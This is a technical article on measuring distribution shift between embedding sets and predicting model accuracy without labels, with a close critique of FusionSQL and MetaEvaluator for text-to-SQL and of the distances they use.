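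None of this undermines FusionSQL's accuracy estimates, since its regression network can learn from any consistently computed numbers. But the mismatch makes the table poor evidence for the labels, and the 6.05 equally poor evidence against them. The printed means and variances give an average squared distance of 4.98 from SParC to CoSQL, compared with 4 for SParC itself, which is a mild shift. Even comparing rows is risky, because Spider's largest variance is 4.90 in one row and 8.05 in another. The rows probably use different samples or PCA axes.

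### One shift counted three times

A shift $v$ in the mean adds $\|v\|^2$ to the Fréchet term, $\|v\|^2/D$ to the sliced term and $\sum_i v_i^2/\sigma_{S,i}^2$ to the average squared distance in the diagonal Mahalanobis variant. Dividing each coordinate by its source standard deviation is otherwise helpful, but it makes the last sum equal to $\|v\|^2$ too. For pure mean shifts, the three terms are then equal up to a constant and their correlation across targets is exactly 1, so three raised values may be only one piece of evidence.

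The scores that Pham and colleagues print point the same way for two of the terms. Across the six rows, the rank correlation between the Fréchet and sliced scores is 0.90, while that between the Fréchet and Mahalanobis scores is −0.17. Six rows with unclear scaling can't settle the matter, but a team can check the overlap on its own data:

1. Choose one source and many targets of equal size, such as one per customer, database or month.
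2. Compute the three terms for each target and subtract the no-shift baseline.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between each pair of terms across the targets.
4. Repeat the calculation with each target left out in turn.

The targets should resemble the shifts the team expects in use, because the correlation between the three distances depends on the mix of shifts among the targets. Targets that differ mostly in their means will make the distances look more redundant than targets that differ in shape.

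A team with few datasets might compare every pair of them, but pairs that share a dataset aren't independent. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) compares six collections of heart ultrasound images, which gives 15 pairs. To see how much the results depended on any one collection, the study excluded each in turn, leaving ten pairs each time. Even with 15 fully independent pairs, an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a wide 95% interval, from about 0.72 to 0.97.

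High correlation between the three numbers doesn't justify adding their raw values, because the Fréchet and sliced terms are in squared units of the embeddings, while the Mahalanobis term has no units. In the table of cases, adding the Fréchet term, the average squared Mahalanobis distance and the unscaled sliced term gives 3.75 for the move along the wide axis and 2.4 for the halved spread. Multiplying every embedding by 10 doesn't change the data's structure, but it changes the sums to 152 and 188, which reverses their order.

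Expressing each term in standard deviations above its no-shift baseline removes the units. A sum of these standardised values still counts a mean shift up to three times. One remedy is to split the terms into parts that overlap less. The Fréchet formula already separates the means from the covariances. For the sliced term, a program can subtract from each slice whatever the projected means and standard deviations explain:

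$$W_2^2-(m_S-m_T)^2-(s_S-s_T)^2,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each projected sample. This remainder is never negative, and apart from sampling noise it is zero when both projections are Gaussian. Averaged over slices and multiplied by $D$, it is 0 for the first four cases in the table, 0.40 for the split cluster and 0.61 for the rare distant group.

The parts also resolve the earlier ambiguity, because the squared distance between the means is 1 when the mean moves along the narrow axis and 0 when the axes stretch and shrink. The ratio of total variances and the standard deviation of the Mahalanobis distances are still useful alongside these parts. Each part needs its own no-shift baseline.

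### Changes that escape all three

Three distances are few given how many ways datasets can differ. In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026) tested 36 methods on simulated data with 2 to 50 variables. The datasets differed in properties such as mean, spread, correlation, skewness and tail heaviness. For comparisons of two datasets, they needed a set of four to six methods for at least one to perform nearly as well as the best method in 90% to 95% of the scenarios.

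*How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) compares two shapes that are hard to distinguish with any of the three distances: a filled disk and a ring whose inner radius is about 30% of its outer radius. With a suitable distribution of points, the ring has the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments as the disk, so the Fréchet term is 0. If both shapes have unit variance along each axis, the sliced term is at most about 0.005, roughly what two samples of 1,000 points from the same distribution would give.

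In two dimensions, the standard deviation of the Mahalanobis distances still reveals the hole, dropping from 0.47 to 0.42. But if the ring occupies just two of 8,192 dimensions and the other coordinates are independent and unchanged, the mean and standard deviation of the distances depend almost entirely on the mean and variance of the squared distances. The ring matches the disk on both, so all three terms miss the change.

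Kaleche also proves a limit on what moments can detect. If the data lie between −1 and 1 on each axis, a test built from moments needs to use moments of order at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/f)}{2\varepsilon}$$

to establish that a feature of size $\varepsilon$ containing a fraction $f$ of the points is present. For a feature of size 0.05 with 1% of the points, the order is at least 46, whereas the Fréchet term uses only the first two. The limit applies to tests based on polynomials in the coordinates. It doesn't apply to kernel tests such as the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar points are within and between the samples. With a Gaussian kernel, a bandwidth sets how close two points must be to count as similar.

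In experiments on text embeddings, Kaleche made windows of 200 embeddings less varied, then applied a linear correction that restored their mean and covariance exactly. Across three embedding sizes, a covariance comparison detected the change with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.66, while a Mahalanobis-based measure scored 0.98 to 1.00.

In a harder test, an optimiser altered the points while also matching their nearest-neighbour distances and their kurtosis, the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distances. Kurtosis then scored 0.61, while comparing the whole distribution of Mahalanobis distances scored 0.95, so averaging had discarded much of the information needed to detect the change. A kernel test with a well-chosen bandwidth scored 1.00. The test shows that detection can depend heavily on which summary a team keeps, although users won't optimise their questions against a monitor in this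 way.

Another approach is persistent homology, which tracks how groups and holes in a point cloud appear and disappear as links are drawn between points further and further apart. The simplest version records the distances at which separate groups merge. *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) tested such measures on shifts designed to keep the centre of the embeddings fixed or nearly fixed. It compared eight topological features with six established methods, using two datasets and two embedding models.

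When the geometry changed but the centre stayed the same, the Wasserstein distance between lists of merging distances had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best established method, a kernel test. The established methods did better when the mixture of subtopics changed, and every method had only moderate success at detecting changes of writing style. A new mixture of subtopics is probably the more common shift for a deployed model, so persistent homology looks more useful as a supplement to the established methods than as a replacement.

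The gap may also depend on the kernel's bandwidth. On the attack that preserves mean and covariance, Kaleche found that the default bandwidth gave an AUROC of 0.60, while a quarter of that bandwidth or less gave 1.00. Persistent homology detected the same attack almost perfectly when summarised by the total lifetime of all features, but it took 4.6 milliseconds per window, compared with 1.0 for the kernel test and 0.04 for kurtosis. A team worried about shape could therefore add a kernel test at several bandwidths before trying persistent homology.

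### Tracing a distance back to examples and features

The Mahalanobis term is the easiest to trace, because each target point has its own distance. A team can read the questions with unusual distances and check which coordinates or principal axes contribute most to those distances.

A Wasserstein distance belongs to a matching between the samples rather than to single points. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, divide it among pairs of points and then among features. Their method, WaX, computes the best matching, holds it fixed and works backwards through the distance formula. Let $\gamma_{kl}$ be the share of mass that the best matching moves from source point $x_k$ to target point $y_l$. For the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, the shares due to a pair and to a feature $i$ are

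$$\frac{\gamma_{kl}\,\|x_k-y_l\|^2}{W_2^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sum_{k,l}\gamma_{kl}\,(x_{ki}-y_{li})^2}{W_2^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1 across all pairs, and also across all features. In the earlier example with source points −1, −1, 1, 1 and target points −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41, the two points that move to the centre account for 85% of the squared distance.

This resembles Lee and Kim's directional split of the Fréchet distance, but it uses the actual points instead of fitted Gaussians, so it can trace changes in the distribution's shape. WaX can also divide the distance among groups of points or subspaces instead of single features. Naumann and colleagues report that its attributions were consistently more accurate than those of the methods they compared it with.

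In high dimensions, most of the distance attributed from modest samples is sampling noise. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in 8,192 dimensions are about 128 apart, so even without a shift, the best matching of two such samples moves every point a long way. A team can reduce the embeddings with PCA first, and should run the same attribution between two halves of the source to see which features or examples stand out without a shift. For the sliced term, sorting already matches the points on each slice, so averaging each point's squared movement over the slices gives its contribution with almost no extra computation.

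*ShapShift* (2026) describes two simpler methods as baselines. Both match source and target points one to one, so the implementation first discards points from the larger sample. One method then selects the features with the largest average squared difference between matched points. The other groups the matched pairs into clusters and calculates each cluster's contribution to the change in the model's average prediction, with the contributions adding up exactly to the total change. These contributions are closer to what a team wants to know than shares of the distance, because a cluster can move a long way without altering any prediction. A text-to-SQL model produces queries rather than a number, so a team would have to substitute a numerical output such as the model's confidence.

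How evenly the matched pairs contribute to the distance can also help identify the kind of change. When the whole cloud shifts without changing shape, every pair contributes equally. When the spread halves, the points furthest from the centre contribute most. With the rare distant group, the 2% of target points that lie 10 standard deviations away account for 99% of the squared Wasserstein distance, so a team can see nearly all of the shift by reading only those questions.

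## Predicting accuracy from the three distances

To turn a shift descriptor into an accuracy estimate, a team needs many other shifts for which it knows both the descriptor and the model's accuracy. Few tasks have enough real labelled datasets, so teams usually make synthetic ones:

1. Build many labelled datasets that differ from the training data in various ways.
2. Run the model on each dataset $j$ and score its answers against the labels, which gives its accuracy $a_j$.
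3. Compute the descriptor $\Delta_j$ between the training data and each dataset.
4. Fit a regression $g$ that predicts accuracy from the descriptor, by minimising $\sum_j\left(g(\Delta_j)-a_j\right)^2$.
5. Compute the descriptor of the unlabelled target and apply $g$ to it.

A whole dataset counts as one training example for the regression, so 10,000 labelled questions may yield only one descriptor and one accuracy.

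### Synthetic test sets for image classifiers

The method comes from image classification. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, started with labelled images from the same source as the training data. For each synthetic dataset, they replaced the backgrounds with a patch from a random photograph and applied three of six transformations, such as rotation and brightness changes. The objects stayed the same, so the labels remained correct. They made 3,000 datasets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of photographs in 12 classes, and used about two thirds of them to fit the regressions.

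One regression predicted accuracy as a linear function of the Fréchet distance. The other was a small neural network that also took in the mean of the features and a condensed version of their covariance matrix. The table compares both predictions with the true accuracy on five real datasets, in percent. The last column gives a simple alternative estimate, the share of images the classifier labeled with confidence above 0.7.

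| Real dataset | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| PASCAL (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The straight line predicted accuracy poorly on Caltech. Its pictures have plain backgrounds, which make them easy to classify but also put them far from the cluttered training photographs. The neural network did better, probably because some synthetic datasets also combined a large distance with high accuracy and the extra inputs let it distinguish such cases.

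The photograph results are weaker evidence than they look, because the three true accuracies are so close together that always predicting their average, 89.5%, would give the same root-mean-square error as the neural network, 3.0 points. The digit results are more convincing, because the two true accuracies are 39 points apart and the network came within about 2 points of both. With the right threshold, the confidence rule's error on photographs was only 1.5 points, but it rose to 7.0 points at a threshold of 0.9, and a team without target labels can't tell which threshold to use.

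### How FusionSQL makes its training examples

Pham and colleagues built FusionDataset, a text-to-SQL corpus, by joining related real tables from public collections into databases. They used existing generators to produce 9.4 million SQL queries, then filtered these by running them and having language models such as GPT-5 judge them. They paired each remaining query with questions in several styles, some with irrelevant details, such as a request for customers who recently went viral on TikTok when the database has no such information. The finished corpus has 3,373,204 question-query pairs over 24,625 databases and cost an estimated $666.

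From this corpus they drew 30,000 sample sets of up to 10,000 pairs each. They computed the three distances between each set and the model's training data, and measured execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the correct query. They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to predict this accuracy from the distances. The base models were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, XiYanSQL-14B and CSC-SQL-7B.

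The sets have to be drawn so that Qwen's accuracy differs between them. Its accuracy on the whole corpus is 77.2%, and across simple random samples of 10,000 pairs it would vary by only about 0.4 points, which leaves almost no variation for fitting the regression. One option would be to draw the sets by difficulty, since Qwen scores 86.5% on the simplest tier of questions and 59.8% on the hardest. Pham and colleagues say the sets span many schemas, query patterns and styles of language, but they don't give the sampling rule, so anyone rebuilding the system from the paper has to choose one.

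The variety of the corpus mattered more than its size. When Pham and colleagues drew the sample sets from WikiSQL instead, the estimates were worse at every sample size, even though WikiSQL has about 80,000 questions.

### Errors on five transfers

Pham and colleagues tested FusionSQL on five transfers, each with a model trained on one benchmark and an unlabelled target from another. They compared it with three other methods, two of which use the model's confidence. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above that threshold. Difference of Confidences (DoC), from *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen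 Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021), subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target from the source accuracy. The third method, ArenaCmp, uses GPT-5 to judge every generated query.

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate test on five other models.

| Transfer | ATC | DoC | GPT-5 judge | FusionSQL | FusionSQL adapted to new models |
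|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SParC to CoSQL | 7.8 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Spider to SynSQL-2.5M | 12.7 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Spider to BIRD | 15.9 | 17.7 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| WikiSQL to Spider | 14.1 | 16.6 | 10.9 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| WikiSQL to Spider 2.0 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 14.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

FusionSQL had the lowest error in every row and was the fastest method, because it needs only embeddings and a small network. An error of 2 to 5 points is small enough to be useful, for example for ruling out a model that is likely to reach 60% accuracy when the task requires 80%.

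But the paper tests only five targets. Its confidence intervals, typically around half a point either way, come from repeating the experiment with five random seeds, so they don't describe how much the error would vary across new databases. One target, FusionDataset, also resembles the training corpus, SynSQL-2.5M, because the OmniSQL project produced the corpus and supplied a generator for FusionDataset. The comparison may also have put ATC and DoC at a disadvantage. Both were designed for classifiers, which give one probability per class, whereas a SQL query is a long sequence of tokens. Pham and colleagues also list DoC with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, although the original method has none.

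FusionSQL's estimates were slightly too low on some easy targets and occasionally too high on hard ones. Any regression with imperfect inputs tends to do this, because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. The overestimates are more serious, since they could lead a team to deploy a model that isn't ready.

The column for new models uses a procedure called Reptile, which learns a starting point for the network from 20 models. It repeatedly takes a few training steps for one model, then moves the starting point towards the result. To adapt the network to a new model, Pham and colleagues run that model on labelled synthetic sets and take a few more training steps. Most of the new models were different-sized members of families already in the training pool. For example, CodeLlama-34B was new, but the pool contained CodeLlama-13B and CodeLlama-7B. Errors might be larger for an unfamiliar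 architecture.

### Constant guesses and small labelled samples

The paper reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 between predicted and true accuracy for individual models, with mean errors below 6 points. Correlations this modest can occur with such small errors only if the true accuracies don't vary much, in which case guessing the same accuracy every time would also do fairly well.

The correlation $r$ between predicted and true accuracies limits how much worse a constant guess could be than FusionSQL's predictions. If the true accuracies have standard deviation $\sigma$, always guessing their average gives a root-mean-square error of $\sigma$, while predictions with correlation $r$ have an error of at least $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The constant guess's error is therefore at most 1.18 times FusionSQL's when $r=0.53$, and 1.40 times when $r=0.70$. For example, if FusionSQL's error were 6 points,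 the constant guess's would be at most 7.1 points when $r=0.53$ and 8.4 points when $r=0.70$.

Comparing FusionSQL with this constant is a little unfair, since nobody knows the average accuracy on the targets in advance. A team could use the average accuracy on the synthetic sets instead, but that might be far off for a hard target like Spider 2.0. Pham and colleagues don't report either version, so it is hard to tell how much of FusionSQL's lead over ATC and DoC comes from the distances. Much of it could come from knowing the usual range of accuracies, which the synthetic sets provide.

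FusionSQL's errors can also be compared with those from a small labelled sample. If the true accuracy is about 70%, scoring $L$ randomly chosen questions gives a mean absolute error of about $0.80\sqrt{0.21/L}$. Matching FusionSQL's errors of 2.1 and 5.3 points would therefore take about 300 and 50 labels respectively, and matching the errors for new models would take about 30 to 50. Avoiding this labelling matters if labels are impossible to get or if there are hundreds of databases to check. For a single important deployment, labelling 50 questions may be better, because the labels also detect concept shift and give an estimate with a known margin of error.

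In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a regression to predict a language model's accuracy from the distribution of its confidence scores, using 91 question-answering datasets and four models. The regression's estimates were on average as good as those from scoring 40 labelled examples. It beat every baseline, including the average accuracy on the training datasets, in 8 of 12 settings.

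Pham and colleagues also fine-tuned FusionSQL on 10% or 25% of the target's labelled examples, but this slightly raised the average error on most transfers, including from 3.7 to 4.0 points on SynSQL-2.5M. Ten percent of that benchmark is about 250,000 examples, enough to estimate accuracy to within about 0.1 points by counting the correct answers. A team with a random labelled sample of the target should first measure accuracy directly on that sample.

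### Giving confidence the same training data

FusionSQL learned from thousands of labelled sets, while ATC and DoC in their basic forms use labels only from the source. The larger errors of ATC and DoC therefore don't show that distances are more informative than confidence.

Guillory and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on image classifiers. They fitted a linear regression to each signal using the same synthetically distorted images, and they did not split similar distortions between fitting and testing, so the test shifts were of new kinds. When the test shifts were also synthetic, the Fréchet distance and DoC tied for best, with a mean error of 3.9 points. Assuming no drop in accuracy gave an error of 33 points.

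The result changed on natural shifts, such as sketches or newly collected photographs. DoC's error was 5.0 points, and the model's average confidence, used directly as the accuracy estimate without any regression, was off by 9.2 points. The Fréchet distance did worse than both. Its regression was fitted on blur and noise, and the drop in accuracy per unit of distance was different for sketches.

Training on labelled sets also improved accuracy predictions based on confidence. DoC's error on the natural shifts was 5.0 points with the regression and 7.2 without it. Pham and colleagues don't report the obvious test for text-to-SQL, which is to compute average confidence on each of FusionSQL's 30,000 sets and train the same network on confidence alone, on the distances alone, and on both together.

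A confidence regression can also work poorly on shifts unlike those it was fitted to. In one experiment, Garg and colleagues fitted DoC to shifts within familiar kinds of animal and applied it to kinds missing from the training data. The regression reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC, which uses no regression, had an error of only 10.2 points.

Another alternative, *Operadic consistency* (2026), predicts accuracy on multi-step questions from a score for how consistent a model's answers are with each other. Its average error is about 3.0 points. But it fits a separate line for each dataset, using eleven other models' known accuracies on that dataset, so it can predict a new model's accuracy only on a dataset that already has labels.

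### MetaEvaluator, the successor to FusionSQL

*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026), by the same team, extends the idea to images and a wider range of models. It describes MetaEvaluator, which uses the same three distances. Its text-to-SQL corpus is the same size as FusionDataset. For image classification, the team added 2.49 million images made by editing real ones with an image generator. The edits changed lighting, materials, camera position, background or context, and an automatic check removed images that no longer matched their label.

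MetaEvaluator gives each model a context vector of 512 numbers, which the network receives alongside the distances. Training alternates between adjusting each model's vector to reduce the error on some synthetic sets, with the network fixed, and adjusting the network on others, with the vectors fixed. A new model gets a fresh vector, which is adjusted in three steps on labelled synthetic sets while the network stays fixed. This lets the network learn what models have in common, while the vector accounts for how the same distance can correspond to a larger drop in accuracy for one model than for another.

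On five new models per task, MetaEvaluator's mean error was 3.7 points for text-to-SQL and 3.8 for images, while ATC was off by more than 17 points on both. The error was 4.7 points for five models treated as black boxes, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with distances computed from BERT embeddings of the models' text outputs. MetaEvaluator compares the target with the model's own training data, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs, and the paper doesn't specify what was used instead in this test.

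The errors grew when the training pool was less similar to the test. They rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points as the share of test architectures represented in the pool fell from at least three quarters to less than one quarter. Reducing the coverage of the synthetic data to a quarter or less raised them to 6.8 points. The higher figures are the better guide for a team with an unusual model or database.

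### Which of the distances does the work

Neither paper removes one distance at a time, so the claim that the three distances complement one another rests on interpretation rather than a measured gain in accuracy. The FusionSQL experiments vary the number and type of slices, the encoder, the regression method, and the number and size of the sample sets. The MetaEvaluator experiments vary the number of sets, the adaptation method and the coverage.

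The three distances may not all be necessary. Pham and colleagues report Fréchet and sliced Wasserstein scores for six comparisons, and the two scores rank the comparisons almost identically. In another of their analyses, a single distance between pooled embeddings correlated with Qwen's accuracy at −0.89 on the transfer from Spider to BIRD and −0.91 from WikiSQL to Spider. Accuracy changed much less with distance on targets that were far from the training data but easy, so the other distances may help there, but nobody has tested this.

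Two baselines in *Learning to Evaluate* come close to an ablation. One, Deng and Zheng's method, uses the Fréchet distance along with feature means and covariances, and had an error of about 12 points on both tasks. This is far above MetaEvaluator's error, but the two systems also differ in how they train and adapt. With the same three distances and network, changing the adaptation method moved the error between 3.3 points with context vectors and 12.5 with the worst alternative. Reptile, which FusionSQL uses, had an error of 9.1 points.

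The other baseline finds the labelled datasets with the most similar distances and averages the model's accuracy on them. Its error was about 10 points, which is surprisingly high. The descriptor has only a few numbers, so thousands of labelled datasets should include close matches for most targets. If close matches have similar accuracies, averaging them should work nearly as well as a neural network. Perhaps the lookup had only a few datasets to search, or the distance with the largest values dominated the comparison. If neither is the case, datasets with similar descriptors often have quite different accuracies, and the descriptor is less informative than MetaEvaluator's error suggests.

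A proper ablation would train the regression on each of the seven combinations of the three distances and compare the results on benchmarks not used in training. This would take little compute, since the distances and accuracies have already been measured and the network is small.

### Targets unlike the synthetic sets

The regression predicts an accuracy for any input, even descriptors far from those it was trained on. Deng and Zheng give the example of a test set with entirely different classes, for which their system would still report an accuracy. They suggest adding such cases to the synthetic sets or detecting and rejecting them. The same problem could arise in text-to-SQL if the target set uses a database dialect, human language or question style that the synthetic corpus lacks.

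Rejection works only if the descriptor is unusual. A target can have ordinary distances and still have an unexpected accuracy, because the same inputs can have different labels. In the earlier flu example, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%. A model that diagnoses flu whenever there is a fever is right 89% of the time on the source. If flu has become more common and its symptoms are unchanged (label shift), the model is right 87% of the time on the target. If the chance of flu given a fever is unchanged (covariate shift), it is right only 82% of the time. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the distances are also the same, and no regression on them can predict both accuracies correctly.

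Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, the target accuracy can be worked out only if assumptions about the shift determine the right answers for the target inputs. *Learning to Evaluate* and FusionSQL assume that accuracy depends on the distances in the same way for real targets as for their synthetic sets, and more unlabelled data can't test this assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for methods that output a set of likely labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that existing estimators mostly assume a single source of change, while in practice a new population and faulty data can occur together.

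### Building a predictor

1. **List the shifts the model is likely to meet**, such as new schemas, harder queries, other dialects or different styles of question, and make labelled sets for each, alone and in combination. Include sets that are far from the training data but easy, and sets that are close but hard. Otherwise the regression will learn that distance always means lower accuracy.
2. **Match the size of the synthetic sets to the target's.** Sampling noise adds more to the Fréchet and sliced terms when samples are small, so a regression trained only on large sets would mistake a small target's noise for a shift.
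3. **Hold out whole kinds of shift.** Thousands of sets drawn from one corpus share many of the same questions, so a random split between training and test sets will make the errors look too small. Leave out one dialect, one group of databases or one real benchmark at a time, and choose the regression by its error on those.
4. **Compare the result with simple alternatives:** the average accuracy on the training sets, the accuracy on the source, ATC, a regression on average confidence that uses the same labelled sets, and a random sample of 50 labelled questions. Then remove each distance in turn, and drop any that doesn't reduce the error on held-out shifts.
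5. **Report an interval.** Both papers list calibrated prediction intervals among their aims, but neither reports one for a single estimate. A simple method is to collect the absolute errors on held-out kinds of shift and use a high quantile as the margin. With nine such errors, the largest gives a 90% interval, provided the new shift is comparable to a random draw from the same pool. Errors on thousands of random sample sets from one corpus would give a much narrower interval that holds only for that corpus.
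6. **Refuse to give an estimate when the descriptor is out of range.** Checking each distance separately isn't enough, because an ordinary Fréchet term and an ordinary Mahalanobis term can form a combination that never occurred in training. Put the distances on a common scale, measure how far the target's descriptor is from its nearest neighbours among the training descriptors, and refuse if this exceeds the 99th percentile for held-out synthetic sets. The team then has to label a sample of the target, and can add it to the training sets for the next version of the predictor.

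## Whether a larger distance means worse performance

A larger distance between embeddings doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because accuracy depends on where the data has moved to. The data may have moved in directions that don't affect the model's predictions, or the new data may be easier. Under pure concept shift, where only the correct answers change, accuracy can fall while the distance stays the same.

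### A large shift that costs nothing

A classifier with just two features can produce each of these cases. Half the source points are in class A, with a first feature of 0, and the other half are in class B, with a first feature of 1. The second feature is a standard Gaussian, independent of the class. Under the true rule, a point belongs to class A if its first feature is below 0.8. The classifier has no training points between 0 and 1, so it puts its boundary halfway, at 0.5, and classifies every source point correctly.

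| Change | Fréchet | Average squared Mahalanobis distance (source: 2) | Sliced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature rises by 10 | 100 | 102 | 50 | 100% |
| First feature rises by 0.6 | 0.36 | 3.44 | 0.18 | 50% |
| First feature falls by 0.6 | 0.36 | 3.44 | 0.18 | 100% |
| True boundary moves from 0.8 to −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% |

The Fréchet term is almost 280 times as large for the harmless shift along the second feature as for the harmful shift along the first. Raising the first feature by 0.6 puts the class A points between the two boundaries, where the classifier wrongly predicts B. Lowering it by the same amount causes no errors, because every point then lies below both boundaries.

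If the right answer for each input stays the same, the change in the error rate has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{err}_T-\mathrm{err}_S=P_T(M)-P_S(M).$$

Here $M$ is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong, and $P_S(M)$ and $P_T(M)$ are the shares of source and target inputs in $M$. In the example, $M$ is the strip between 0.5 and 0.8. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) use a result like this in *When to Trust a PFN* to explain why no monitor based on features alone can respond only to harmful shifts. A distance measures all movement, including movement that never crosses into or out of $M$, and finding $M$ requires labels.

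### What transport bounds assume

Generalisation bounds based on the Wasserstein distance seem to contradict this, since they limit how much worse a model can do on the target. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average unsquared distance moved under the cheapest matching. Let $\ell_S(z)$ and $\ell_T(z)$ be the model's expected loss on an input with embedding $z$, under the source's and the target's right answers. Suppose that moving an embedding by a distance $a$ changes $\ell_S$ by at most $c\,a$. Matching each target point with source points and averaging over the pairs then gives

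$$R_T-R_S\;\le\;c\,W_1(S,T)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim T}\left[\ell_T(z)-\ell_S(z)\right],$$

where $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the average losses on source and target.

The last part is concept shift, and a bound depends on assuming that it is zero or small. The bound also requires a finite $c$, which often rules out plain accuracy. In the example, two class A points at 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical, but the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. A smooth loss avoids this problem, although $c$ is rarely known for a real network.

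Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is only an upper limit on the loss. A larger distance raises that limit, but the loss need not rise, as the first row of the table shows. The Fréchet and sliced terms don't give an upper limit, because they bound the transport distance only from below.

Estimating $W_1$ directly doesn't help much in high dimensions. Two samples of 10,000 points from the same standard Gaussian in 8,192 dimensions are more than 100 apart in $W_1$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is then uninformative unless $c$ is below 0.01.

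### Similar distances, different losses

CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with artificial corruptions such as noise or reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) used the features of a ResNet-50 classifier to measure the Fréchet distance between the training images and images with each of 14 types of corruption. Two of the corrupted sets had nearly the same distance, 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier's accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. When they measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy instead, two sets at 87.63 and 88.35 had accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

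These pairs are hand-picked, so they don't show how closely distance and accuracy correlate over the whole collection. They do limit how well the Fréchet distance alone can predict accuracy. Any smooth function of that distance predicts nearly the same accuracy for both sets, so it must be wrong by about 7 points or more on at least one of them.

A larger distance can also go with a smaller drop in performance. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on text from five other language models. They measured how far each model's text was from ChatGPT's, using DeBERTa embeddings reduced to 64 dimensions. Across the 25 pairs of detector and language model, the Spearman correlation between the Fréchet distance and the drop in AUROC was −0.369 ($p=0.070$). On a second set of questions, it was −0.322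 ($p=0.117$).

The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT, with Fréchet distances of 0.40 and 0.47, compared with 0.65 to 0.87 for the other three. Yet the DistilBERT detector's AUROC fell by 0.080 and 0.085 on text from the Qwen models, and by only 0.053 and 0.009 on text from two Llama models that were further away. This is probably because the detectors have to separate machine text from human text, so their performance depends on how close the new text is to human writing, which its distance from ChatGPT's text doesn't measure.

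The evidence for a negative relation is weaker than the p-values suggest. All five detectors share the same five distances, so the 25 pairs are far from independent. The DeBERTa detector also goes against the pattern, since it improved on the new models, and most on one of the Qwen models. The study does rule out a strong positive relation, at least for these detectors.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, which classifies tissue images as tumour or normal by comparing them with short text descriptions. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and the target images came from two hospitals with different scanners. For each target hospital, Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images and divided every distance by its no-shift baseline.

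At both hospitals, the maximum mean discrepancy and a Wasserstein distance, for which the paper cites work on the sliced version, were about 25 times their baselines. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times its baseline at the first hospital and 270 times at the second. AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the second, despite its larger Mahalanobis distance. Twenty batches from one hospital share a scanner and a staining method, so this is a comparison of only two cases. It shows that a very large shift can be harmless, but not how often that happens.

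The fourth study measures distance on raw data instead of embeddings. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tests Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two general forecasting models, on traffic sensor readings. In each of three datasets, it compares weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with those in a held-out area. It scores each shift by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of readings.

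In the LargeST-SD dataset, weekends had the smallest distance of the three shifts, 55.1, but raised Chronos-2's average error by 29%. Off-peak hours had the largest distance, 142.2, and lowered the error by 34%. Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and the change in error was −0.47 ($p=0.20$).

Part of the explanation is the way these models process their input. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of each stretch of readings and divides by the standard deviation, makes its forecast, then reverses both steps. For any $a>0$ and any $b$, its forecast $f$ therefore satisfies

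$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b.$$

If every reading rises by $b$, the forecast also rises by $b$ and the error stays the same, but the Wasserstein distance is $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large. The average traffic level corresponds to the feature that doesn't matter in the two-feature example.

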